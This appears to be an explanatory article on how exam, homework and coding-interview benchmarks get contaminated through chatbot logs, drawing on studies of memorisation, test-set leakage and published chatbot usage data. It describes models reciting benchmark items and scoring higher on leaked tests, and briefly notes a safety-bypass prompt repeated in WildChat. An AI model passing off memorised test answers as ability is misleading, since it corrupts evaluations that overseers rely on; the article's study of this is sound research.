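# Why exam, homework and coding-interview benchmarks are exposed to contamination from chat logs

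## Benchmarks, contamination and chat logs

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to score and compare models. Each question with its answer is a test item. Many well-known benchmarks use school maths problems, exam questions or the small programming tasks that employers set in interviews, and people bring the same kinds of questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT. The companies behind the chatbots store these conversations, and some train later models on them. A later model may therefore have seen a benchmark's questions, perhaps with the answers, before researchers test it on them. Contamination is the presence in training data of test items, or of text close enough to them to raise the score. Chat-log contamination is the case in which the items reached the model through users' conversations.

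### What a score is evidence of

A benchmark score is interesting because the questions are a sample. If a model gets 90% of several thousand questions right, readers infer that it would do about as well on similar questions, and developers often invite a larger inference. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes how model releases tend to print benchmark scores beside human ones, suggesting that the model equals or beats a typical graduate or even an expert. A common benchmark for these comparisons is MMLU, which has thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects.

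All of this assumes that the questions were new to the model. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by working through it and the other by using the answer key. The score alone does not distinguish them. Models pose a further difficulty because outsiders usually cannot inspect their training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, lists contamination among the reasons why test results are a poor guide to how systems perform in real use. Memorising part of an answer, or closely related material, can also make a score invalid, according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025).

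How much can a leaked test do? Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on web text into which they had mixed anything from zero to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Up to about ten copies made almost no difference to the models' scores. At around 100 copies the scores jumped to the ceiling. Then the researchers reworded the problems and left the numbers alone, or left the wording alone and changed the numbers, and in both cases the scores dropped back to those of models that had never seen the test. The models had learned solutions by heart and no mathematics to speak of. (The largest had 344 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is tiny by commercial standards. Larger models gained more from the same number of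 copies, so 100 is not a threshold to carry over to ChatGPT.)

Released models show the same thing on a larger scale. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a public model from the Chinese company Baidu, often answered a test question and then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, although none of them was in its input. It once reproduced a typing error from the original. It recited 80% of the items in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. When every recited item was counted as wrong, its GSM8K score fell from 91% to 17%, and its average over 20 benchmarks dropped from first to last among four models. That correction is harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of those problems without having seen them, but no one can tell which.

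### Two stages of training

Developers build a chatbot's model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, they feed it a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) consider it nearly inevitable that test items get into the pre-training data, because people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets soon after release.

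Post-training comes afterwards and uses far less computing power. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or let it produce its own and reward the better ones. In maths and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the reward can be automatic. Companies say little about the data used in either stage. Anthropic, for instance, describes the training data of its model Claude Fable 5.1 as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. The term "private datasets" could cover many kinds of data.

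The effect of contamination depends on when a test item enters training. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, report that early contamination gives a sharp boost that then fades, while late contamination leaves a larger gap in the end. However, *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports that a contaminated model's advantage almost vanished after continued pre-training on fresh text, then returned with post-training, which added up to 4 points to benchmark scores, so a check of the base model alone would have missed the contamination.

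### Three families of question

The benchmarks at issue fall into three families. An exam-derived item looks like something from a professional or school test, usually with options to choose from, as in MMLU. An invented example:

> A firm has current assets of $90,000 and current liabilities of $60,000. What is its current ratio? (A) 0.67 (B) 1.5 (C) 2.5 (D) 30,000

The answer is B. Homework-style items are the word problems of school maths, GSM8K being the standard case:

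> A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls before noon. How many rolls are left?

The answer is 22, and the model has to produce it without any options. Coding-interview items ask for a short program:

> Write a function that takes a list of positive whole numbers and a limit, and returns the length of the longest unbroken stretch whose sum stays within the limit. For the list 4, 2, 1, 5 and the limit 7, it should return 3.

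In coding benchmarks such as HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, any program that works is a correct answer, and the benchmark includes tests that run the program and check its output. A leak can therefore involve the question, a reference solution or the tests.

### Inside a chat log

A chat log is the stored record of a conversation between a user and a chatbot. Companies rarely publish theirs, so most of what outsiders know comes from a few public collections. One of the largest is *WildChat*. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record and release what they typed. They collected about a million conversations. Each entry contains the user's request, everything said earlier in the conversation, the model's reply, the time, some browser information, and a scrambled version of the user's internet address.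 About 41% of the conversations have more than one exchange.

Suppose a pupil pastes in the baker problem and adds "explain every step, I keep getting 28". The chatbot wrongly answers 12. The pupil replies that the answer sheet gives 22, and the chatbot tries again. The log now contains a homework question word for word, an instruction, a wrong solution, the official answer, and probably a correct solution. Cheng and colleagues distinguish contamination by the question alone from contamination by question and answer together, and one message can move a chat from the first kind to the second.

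Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, named this route "indirect data leaking" and made the first systematic count of it. They argue that the instructions around a pasted item make it harder to filter out and may also make it better training material than plain text. A log that contains a test question may well contain a bad answer to it, even after the user has criticized the first reply. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) pairs users' criticisms with the revised replies and asks human judges whether each revision fixed the problem, and some revisions did not. In WildChat dialogues, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that weaker models could fail to act on the feedback, and that even a stronger model's answer did not always improve with it.

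Public collections also differ in what they leave out. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another set of a million conversations, comes from a demonstration site where people tried out various models between April and August 2023. *RAW* (2026), a study of chatbot refusals, notes that the released version has neither timestamps nor user identifiers. If the baker problem appeared there forty times, no one could tell whether forty pupils had each pasted it or one researcher had pasted it repeatedly to test models.

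### The same question, or the same kind of question

If the training data contains the baker problem, or a close rewording ("6 trays of a dozen rolls, 50 gone by noon, how many remain?"), that is item leakage. The problem "A library has 9 shelves of 14 books and lends out 80. How many books are still there?" has a new story, new numbers and a different answer (46), but it is also solved by multiplying and then subtracting. A model that has practised on the library problem and thousands like it, but has never seen the baker problem, has trained on similar questions.

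Item leakage is plainly a fault in the test. Training on similar questions is much harder to object to, since schools routinely prepare pupils the same way. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, say it is not malpractice but show that it can badly distort comparisons between models. Among 56 base models, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones that had used the same computing power by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on multiple-choice questions and maths problems, the newer models' lead almost disappeared. That lead seems to have come mostly from more training on those types of question.

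Practice can also change what a question tests. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) suggests, as a thought experiment, that a model may have to reason through a GSM8K-style problem if it has seen only three like it, but may solve it by something closer to muscle memory if it has seen 10,000.

Some examples fall between the two cases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) study what they call semantic duplicates, training examples that share the logic of a test item but word it differently, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. The library problem would arguably qualify. They trained Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on such duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles set in long stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on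 the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. Accuracy did not change on a separate benchmark of detective stories, but this is a weak comparison because the model started near chance there. Training on texts that merely resembled MuSR items brought almost no gain.

This seems to conflict with the MATH experiment, where changing the numbers eliminated all of the models' gains. The most likely explanation is that Schaeffer and colleagues used very small models that could do little except memorise, while Olmo 3 was already competent and trained on step-by-step solutions from a stronger model. Either way, knowing that the exact question was not in the data is less reassuring than it sounds.

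The distinction also affects what a new test can reveal. Memorising the baker problem does not help a model solve a new one, but a model with plenty of practice on similar problems may score equally well on both.

### The argument in five links

The case for blaming chat logs is a chain:

1. People write these questions for other people who want the answers, such as pupils, exam candidates and job applicants.
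2. Those people paste the questions into chatbots.
3. The pasted text matches actual test items.
4. The logs enter training and raise later models' scores.
5. Scores therefore fall on fresh replicas, meaning newly written tests that match the old ones in style and difficulty and that no model has trained on (GSM1k, a counterpart to GSM8K, is one), and chat logs are the cause.

Each link can fail even if the others hold. A benchmark's writers may have created its questions only to test models, in which case no student was ever assigned them. Students may paste in a lot of homework from their own textbooks, which gives the logs similar questions but hardly any test items. A company may filter its logs or never train on them. If it does train on them, an item that appears only twice may leave no trace in the model. A model can also score lower on a new replica of a benchmark because the replica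 is harder, or because the original leaked from a source other than chat logs. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* lists several other sources: copied benchmark files, blog posts and teaching materials, training sets full of benchmark-like questions, and test items that developers included on purpose.

Showing that exam, homework and interview benchmarks are the most exposed would require comparing them with other benchmarks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data than hard ones, which specialists write under controlled conditions and which circulate less widely. If so, familiar school questions would leak more than specialist ones even without chatbots.

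Students' chats alone do not easily explain the ERNIE results either. The model recited most of GSM8K and 96% of HumanEval, as the chat-log argument would predict. But it also recited 35% of the main set of GPQA, graduate-level science questions that experts wrote to test models, and no complete item from MATH-500, a selection of competition maths problems. A model can benefit from items it cannot recite in full, so the zero for MATH-500 does not prove that those problems stayed out of training. The order of the recited questions may be better evidence. In the examples that *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* prints, they follow the order of the test set, which suggests a copied dataset file rather than questions typed in separately by many students.

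## Questions written for people and questions written for models

The argument's first claim is that people write these questions for other people, who then have a reason to want the answers. That is true of nearly every question in MMLU and several other benchmarks, but not in GSM8K or HumanEval. This claim is easier to check than the other four because a benchmark's makers usually describe the source of their questions in the paper introducing it.

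### Borrowed from real tests

Students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). The sources include practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and for the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, along with undergraduate course questions and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books. Some questions on moral scenarios, however, come from an earlier dataset built to test models. Most of the questions came from PDFs or from websites that kept the answers on a separate page, so a model trained on web pages would not necessarily have seen the two together. A chat log can contain both the question and its answer, as with the baker problem.

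Some of these questions are still easy to find. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports a web search for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. For 13.8% of them, the search results contained much of the wording and the correct answer. The search could not separate original practice tests from copies of MMLU itself, so the figure is a poor guide to how many students might come across a question.

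*AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) is closer still to real exams. Its 8,062 questions come from the Gaokao (China's college entrance exam), the American SAT, the LSAT for law schools, civil service exams and school maths competitions. The Gaokao and SAT questions were taken from public websites, but much of the rest came from earlier AI datasets. These included the LSAT questions, from tests given between 1991 and 2016, which had already circulated as data files.

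MedQA's questions, all free online, come from real and mock medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. For copyright reasons, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, shuffled the options in the American and mainland Chinese questions and deleted one wrong answer from each, leaving four. These changes could help trace a leak. A question that appears in a chat with its original five options was probably pasted by someone revising for the exam, while one with the benchmark's four options in the benchmark's order probably came from the dataset.

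ARC, a set of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions for pupils aged about 8 to 13, also comes from human tests. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018, *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*) needed several months to find the questions because most exam boards release few practice tests. Each public question is more exposed to contamination as a result, since pupils practise on the same few papers.

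The MATH problems come from American school competitions such as the AMC and the more selective AIME. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) notes that many of them are available on the website of Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a community for young mathematicians. Users of the AoPS Wiki post competition problems with solutions, and *BRIGHT* (2024), a benchmark for search systems, had to compare the problems it took from the wiki with MATH to avoid duplicates. The best model in the MATH paper got only about 7% of the problems right, but the paper already remarked that even 40% would have "ramifications for cheating on homework".

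For programming, *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) introduced a set of 10,000 problems from Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces, sites where programmers practise and compete. *CodeJudge-Eval* (2024) adds LeetCode, which is popular with people preparing for job interviews, to these sources. Half of the APPS problems are labelled "interview", including 3,000 of the 5,000 in the test set. The label refers to difficulty, so a Kattis problem rated between 3 and 5 gets it whether or not an employer has ever used the problem. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records their dates, so researchers can separate problems published before a model's training from those published after it.

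### Written to resemble a test

GSM8K's problems resemble school homework, but they didn't come from schools. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, deliberately avoided scraping problems from the web. They hired freelancers through Upwork to write the first thousand, then used the data-labelling company Surge AI to reach about 8,500, of which roughly 1,000 form the test set. They also gave the writers draft questions generated by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Writers could use a draft unchanged, edit it or ignore it, so some of the problems may have been first written by a model.

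HumanEval has a similar history. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describe 164 original problems, "some comparable to simple software interview questions". They wrote the problems by hand because their model had trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, where more than ten repositories already held solutions to Codeforces problems of the kind found in APPS. This kept out known copies but, as they acknowledge, did not guarantee that the problems were new. One example is to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, an exercise that many programming teachers must have set.

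The boundary is more porous in MBPP, a set of 974 short Python tasks. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, had Google's in-house crowdworkers write them and allowed the workers to consult the internet. One task is to sort a list by merge sort, a standard method that beginners everywhere learn. A student could easily paste in nearly the same request without having heard of MBPP. (Austin and colleagues did find little overlap between the benchmark's solutions and the text their own models had trained on.)

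Of these benchmarks, GPQA is the most like an exam but has the least connection to a classroom. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its multiple-choice questions to be hard for people outside their field. By contrast, *USA* (2026) tests models on part of the SciBench benchmark, 105 problems from the textbook *Atkins' Physical Chemistry*. Those are real homework problems, because lecturers can assign them and people who own the book can get stuck on them. GSM8K's problems are in the style of homework.

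### No human audience

Other benchmarks do not resemble tests for people. HellaSwag gives the model the start of an everyday scene, taken from a video caption or a how-to article, and four endings, from which it must choose the sensible one. WinoGrande has sentences with a gap, similar to "Ann lent Beth an umbrella because ___ had come without one", and the model must choose the name that fills it. BIG-Bench Hard collects tasks on which earlier models did badly, such as closing a long string of brackets or keeping track of who holds which ball after several swaps. A few of its tasks would fit in a puzzle book, but a teacher would find most of them odd.

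When Hendrycks and colleagues explained why MMLU was needed, they wrote that HellaSwag and similar benchmarks test "abilities that almost every child has". People don't study for tests of these abilities, so only someone testing a model has a reason to paste the questions into a chatbot.

| Benchmark | Origin of the questions | Who has a reason to paste the exact question |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Free practice exams, courses, books | Students, exam candidates |
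| AGIEval | Entrance and qualifying exams, maths contests | Exam candidates |
| MedQA | Real and mock medical licensing exams | Medical students |
| ARC | School science tests | Pupils, parents, teachers |
| MATH | School maths contests | Contest entrants |
| APPS | Programming practice and contest sites | Programmers, job seekers |
| LiveCodeBench | Dated programming contests | Programmers, job seekers |
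| GSM8K | Paid writers, sometimes using GPT-3 drafts | Model testers |
| HumanEval | Written by hand for the benchmark | Model testers |
| MBPP | Google crowdworkers | Model testers; beginners, for stock exercises |
| GPQA | Subject experts | Model testers |
| HellaSwag | Captions and how-to articles, with false endings | Model testers |
| WinoGrande | Crowdworkers | Model testers |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Researchers' tasks for models | Model testers, with few exceptions |

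These last benchmarks are the natural comparison for exam, homework and interview questions, but they are going out of use. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) reviews 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to report their models' performance. After 2023, the three companies adopted many more tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but no new ones of commonsense reasoning or reading comprehension. Testers therefore also give exam-like benchmarks more attention, which can leak the questions even when no student is involved.

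### What users of a chatbot can supply

A nursing student may well paste in a question that is also in MMLU, and a SAT candidate may paste in one from AGIEval. But no teacher had set GSM8K's test items before the benchmark appeared, and no interviewer had asked HumanEval's. A teacher could have copied one into a worksheet since then, but that is probably rare. For these two benchmarks, pupils and job seekers mostly add similar questions to chat logs rather than the test items themselves.

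Training on questions that only resemble a benchmark's can still raise a model's score. For *TinyGSM* (2023), researchers used GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to generate word problems in the style of GSM8K with solutions in Python. Training on them raised a small model's score on GSM8K's test set from 44.6% to 68.2%. The solutions were tidy and uniform, unlike chats, so the result shows how much training on similar questions can help under favourable conditions.

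Developers can also get real homework from sources other than chat logs. Hendrycks and colleagues released a training set alongside MATH that contains more than 100,000 exercises from Khan Academy, a free online school, and about five million computer-generated ones. A model with 0.1 billion parameters trained on this set did about as well as a model 130 times larger that had not trained on it.

### How many copies reach training

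A rough formula helps to compare benchmarks:

> expected training copies of an item = people who meet it × share who paste it × share of those chats used in training × share of those that survive filtering

The numbers in this section are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. If 50,000 people work through a free practice exam and 2% of them paste a particular question into a chatbot, 1,000 chats will contain that question. If the company selects 1% of its chats for training, 10 of those will be included. If half of the 10 survive the filters that remove duplicates and known test questions, the model will be trained on 5 copies.

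Suppose only 500 people, all model testers, ever see a given GSM8K item, and 10% of them submit it to this company's chatbot. That produces 50 chats. Taking 1% of them gives an expected 0.5 chats, which filtering reduces to 0.25. If the testers acted independently, about 22% of such items would appear in the training data at least once, or about 220 of GSM8K's 1,000 test questions. In practice, testers submit whole files, so it is more likely that nearly all of the items get in or that none do.

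The next table changes one input of the practice-exam example at a time. The upper figure for people is the number who take the SAT each year, according to Zhong and colleagues.

| Input (starting value) | Low value | Copies | High value | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who meet the item (50,000) | 500 | 0.05 | 1.7 million | 170 |
| Share who paste it (2%) | 0.2% | 0.5 | 20% | 50 |
| Share of chats used (1%) | 0% | 0 | 100% | 500 |
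| Share surviving filters (50%) | 1% | 0.1 | 100% | 10 |

If a company never trains on its users' conversations, chat logs contaminate no benchmark. If it does train on them and treats all chats alike, the share it uses multiplies every estimate equally, without changing the ranking of benchmarks. The estimated exposure of the practice-exam item is 20 times that of the GSM8K item because people pasted it 1,000 times instead of 50. The ranking therefore depends on the first two inputs, mainly the number of people, which varies far more.

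Filtering affects the ranking somewhat, because developers filter for the benchmarks they know about. A filter that looks for the exact text of GSM8K may miss a question that a user has reworded. Song, Yan and colleagues point out in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions can remain after developers remove the original questions, and can still lead a model to the answer. Chats about homework are mostly made up of such material.

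The factor of 20 is uncertain because it depends on two assumptions. The first is that each person submits the item once, but a tester may run the same benchmark on a chatbot repeatedly, after every update or with different instructions. If each tester submits the file 20 times, the GSM8K item also reaches 5 copies and the difference disappears. The second is that only 10% of testers submit the item to this particular chatbot. If all of them did, the estimate would be 2.5 copies even without repeats.

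A given practice question may also reach fewer people than one would expect, because an exam's candidates spread their practice over many questions. *Self-Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend with Large-Scale Multi-Subject Question-Answering Data* (2021) describes a collection of 638,436 different, freely accessible Chinese questions from real and mock exams. If a million learners each did 500 questions picked evenly from that pool, an average question would reach only about 780 of them. With the other inputs unchanged, that gives 0.08 training copies, fewer than for the GSM8K item. Questions for the American bar exam are much scarcer. Hendrycks and colleagues put the number available for its multiple-choice part at under 5,000. If 50,000 candidates each worked through 1,000 of those, every question would reach about 10,000 people and yield one copy, nearly 13 times the estimate for the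 Chinese exam questions.

Lookalikes must be counted differently, because it does not matter which question a pupil pastes. If a million pupils each paste ten word problems, the same training and filtering shares leave 50,000 of those problems in the training data, very possibly none of which are in GSM8K.

### Harder cases

"Two Sum" is the first problem on LeetCode and probably the most famous. It asks for the two numbers in a list that add up to a given target. If five million people have met it, the formula gives 500 copies in chats. These would add little to what a model already has from the web, where solutions are everywhere, and many users would type only the problem's name instead of pasting its text. "Two Sum" also shows that an original programming question can closely resemble an existing one. One of HumanEval's hand-written problems asks whether any two numbers in a list add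 up to zero, and anyone who has practised "Two Sum" has already practised most of what it requires.

The number of people who sat an exam is a poor guide to how many might put its questions into a chatbot. *AGIEval* reports that about 3,000 pupils a year sit the AIME, but none of them can use a chatbot in the exam room. Everyone who sat the LSAT papers in *AGIEval* did so years before ChatGPT existed. The relevant people are those who practise on a retired paper afterwards, and there could be many more or many fewer of them than there were candidates. For example, people may go on reading an old AIME problem on the AoPS Wiki for decades.

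Live exams that the board keeps secret are among the least exposed to contamination from chat logs. Candidates have no chatbot during the exam and can at most type in the questions they remember afterwards. If the board never releases the paper, its questions are also unlikely to end up in a public benchmark.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 on free sample papers and on 2,173 self-assessment questions that the researchers had bought from the body behind the US medical licensing exam. Suppose 5,000 students buy such a set and, because they paid for it, a fifth of them paste a given question into a chatbot. That makes 1,000 chats and 5 training copies, the same as for the free practice exam. But a paywalled question should have far fewer copies on the open web, so students' chats could account for most of the copies in a model's training data. If chat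 logs are the main source of leaks for any exam questions, they are probably the main source for paid questions like these, which most public benchmarks do not contain.

The formula predicts almost no copies of GPQA questions from ordinary students, because no lecturer set them as coursework. The GPQA items that ERNIE recited almost certainly came from somewhere else. The answers are hard to look up. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the relevant field got only 34% of the questions right, when guessing would give 25%, although they had full access to the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. But researchers around the world have downloaded the file that contains the questions. Some of them take care not to spread the questions further. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language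 Models?* (2026), for instance, neither reprints nor paraphrases any of them because of the risk of leakage.

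## What students, job seekers and others ask chatbots

About one in ten ChatGPT messages is a request for tutoring or teaching, so learners clearly take a lot of their work to chatbots. The argument that chat logs contaminate benchmarks depends on a narrower claim, that people paste in questions someone else wrote. Companies and researchers have published plenty about chatbot use, but nearly all of it sorts conversations by topic, which doesn't show whether a user copied a question from an exam paper or made it up.

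### Three sources, one set of labels

The most useful comparison comes from *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test of how well models write step-by-step instructions. To find out how often people ask for such instructions, Chang and colleagues sorted messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-4.8M, a larger release of WildChat, into the same categories, about two dozen, that OpenAI had used for a sample of ChatGPT messages. The table gives the categories closest to benchmark questions, followed by some that show how the sources differ.

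| Type of request | ChatGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat-4.8M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2% | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| Computer programming | 4.2% | 13.2% | 8.8% |
| Mathematical calculation | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Data analysis | 0.4% | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| Writing fiction | 1.4% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Greetings and chitchat | 2.0% | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Questions about the model itself | 0.4% | 4.7% | 1.1% |

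Most homework, exam practice and interview problems would probably fall in the first three rows. These rows account for about 17% of ChatGPT use, 23% of LMSYS-Chat-1M and 17% of WildChat. The totals are fairly close, but the mix differs. Both public collections have less tutoring than ChatGPT and two to three times the share of programming, and WildChat has half the share of calculation. Estimates of ChatGPT's own logs based on these collections would probably be too low for schoolwork and too high for code.

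Chang and colleagues attribute the differences to access, because the public collections come from free sites open to anyone and the ChatGPT figures describe a commercial product. The last row of the table fits this explanation, since visitors to the LMSYS site asked about the model itself nearly twelve times as often as ChatGPT users did, as one would expect of people who came to try out models.

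Timing probably also matters. The LMSYS conversations date from 2023, while the ChatGPT figures average over a year that began in May 2024. During that year, the combined share of programming, calculation and data analysis in ChatGPT fell from 12% to about 5%. These categories make up 18% of LMSYS-Chat-1M and 15.5% of WildChat, so a comparison made in mid-2024 would have shown a much smaller gap.

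### Inside the ChatGPT figures

The ChatGPT column comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned each message to a category, using up to ten earlier messages in its conversation as context. No human read the messages. To check the method, the researchers compared the model's labels with human labels on conversations from WildChat and found the two correlated highly.

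The sample leaves out everyone who gave an age under 18, which removes most of the people who have school maths homework and might paste in a problem like those in GSM8K or a science question like those in ARC. It also leaves out people who used ChatGPT without logging in, and it covers only personal accounts. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that its later sample, which has the same restriction to personal accounts, understates educational use because it excludes the company's education products. So 10.2% is more likely to be too low than too high as a measure of how much tutoring ChatGPT does.

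Chatterji and colleagues also excluded users who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages, so their sample resembles the pool of possible training data more closely than a sample of all users would. Among users who gave their age, those between 18 and 25 sent about 46% of the messages.

OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular series called Signals. *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 but reports only broad topics. Tutoring falls under "practical guidance", along with how-to advice, creative ideas and tips on health and fitness, so the series can't show whether tutoring has grown or shrunk since the original study. Practical guidance as a whole was still among the leading uses in August 2026. More than a billion people used ChatGPT that month, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

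### Where the public logs came from

Zhao and colleagues ran two WildChat chatbots, one with GPT-3.5 and one with GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. Visitors didn't need an account. The million-conversation release contains chats from about 205,000 internet addresses between April 2023 and the end of April 2024. The United States accounts for 22% of the data, Russia for 16% and mainland China for 10%, and a little over half of the exchanges are in English. No one knows how old the users were, so the share who were schoolchildren could be large or close to zero.

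Free, anonymous access to a chatbot attracts some users more than others. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), a study of the personal information people disclose in WildChat, suggests that some visitors used the chatbot for things that might have led OpenAI to block them, such as erotic stories. Pupils who could already use ChatGPT had less reason to seek out this chatbot.

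Zhao and colleagues published a very different breakdown from Chang and colleagues. They ran an automatic classifier on 1,000 conversations and reported the results for opening messages in English. Writing help, including creative writing, made up 61.9%, coding 6.7% and mathematical reasoning 6.1%. In Chang and colleagues' figures, all the writing categories together, from translation to fiction, make up about 35%, and calculation 1.5%. The two teams used different releases and different mixes of languages, but the fourfold difference in maths probably has more to do with how each scheme defines its categories. "Mathematical reasoning" can include a request to explain a proof, which OpenAI's scheme would count as tutoring.

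A few heavy users also skew the counts of what people ask chatbots. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-4 sort English WildChat conversations by task, then checked 20 examples of each task by hand and found about 89% of the labels correct. Writing stories was the most common task in a random sample of 1,000 conversations, but requests for explanation came first in a sample of 5,000 that included at most one conversation per IP address. So a typical WildChat visitor was more likely to want an explanation than a story, while some heavy users asked for stories repeatedly.

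Counts of repeated text need the same caution. Zhao and colleagues found one prompt for getting round the chatbot's safety rules 3,903 times, but it came from only 211 users, who had sent it about 18 times each on average. The same could be true of a repeated test question. (The 5,000-conversation sample can't help here, because Mireshghallah and colleagues also removed conversations that began with the same 20 characters.)

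Some of the repeated text in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) may come from scripts. The conversations come from a free website that offered 25 models and, like WildChat, required no registration. Visitors could talk to one model, choose two to compare, or put the same question to two anonymous ones. The researchers published rankings of the models to keep people interested. Almost half of the conversations are with one model, Vicuna-13B, from the family that the site offered by default.

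Zheng and colleagues used a computer to group the prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters by similarity. Two of the clusters contained many prompts built on the same template, which they suspected someone had generated with a script and submitted in batches. A researcher testing a model has more reason to do this than a student with a worksheet. Zheng and colleagues also warned that the collection might contain questions from the MMLU benchmark.

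Zheng and colleagues also reported that most of the questions were about coding and software, based on five of the 20 clusters. This is hard to reconcile with the 13.2% that Chang and colleagues found in the same data. One likely reason is that Zheng and colleagues counted prompts, including follow-ups, and ignored any shorter than 32 characters, which would have removed most greetings. They also ignored prompts longer than 1,536 characters (roughly 250 words), which would have removed long reading-comprehension questions pasted in with their passages.

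### Coursework on Claude

The most direct evidence about students comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. For a 2025 report on university students, the company narrowed about a million conversations down to roughly 575,000 academic ones, according to Tulane University's *How Students Actually Use AI, When No One Is Watching*. Software sorted the conversations, as in the ChatGPT study.

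The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds* reports that computer science students made up 38.6% of the users in the sample but only 5.4% of students in the United States. Downes, in *Anthropic Education Report*, calls them early adopters and wonders whether some of the "students" were teachers. That would matter for contamination, because a lecturer who asks for comments on a draft exam may paste in the official answers along with the questions. Anthropic later studied teaching staff separately, using about 74,000 conversations from people who work in higher education.

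The student report comes closer than the others to separating pasted assignments from requests for explanation. Anthropic divided the conversations by whether the student wanted a problem solved or content produced, and by whether the student worked through it with Claude or asked directly for the result. Each of the four combinations accounted for between 23% and 29% of conversations, and the two direct ones together made up 47%, so students directly asked for a solution in just under a quarter of the conversations, or about 135,000. The Decoder's examples include multiple-choice questions on machine learning and English tests for which students wanted only the answers.

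Pasted questions could make up more or less than that quarter. A student can ask for a direct solution to a problem of their own, such as an error in a project. But the pupil who pasted in the baker problem and asked Claude or ChatGPT to explain every step would probably count as collaborative, although the log would contain the entire question.

If students produce much of this traffic, it should fall during their holidays. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) puts coursework at 19% of conversations on Claude's website in November 2025 and 12% in February 2026. The share fell by 12 percentage points in countries where students were on winter break during the second period and by 5 points where classes were in session, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. The 7-point difference is a fair estimate of the holidays' effect,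 provided the two groups of countries didn't differ in some other way.

A more ordinary explanation for the 5-point fall during term is that many new users had joined, partly after a Super Bowl advertising campaign, and mostly wanted help with personal matters. The number of coursework conversations still rose from November to February if total traffic grew by more than about 58%. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduced denser sampling that can show usage hour by hour, which should make it easier to follow coursework through a school break.

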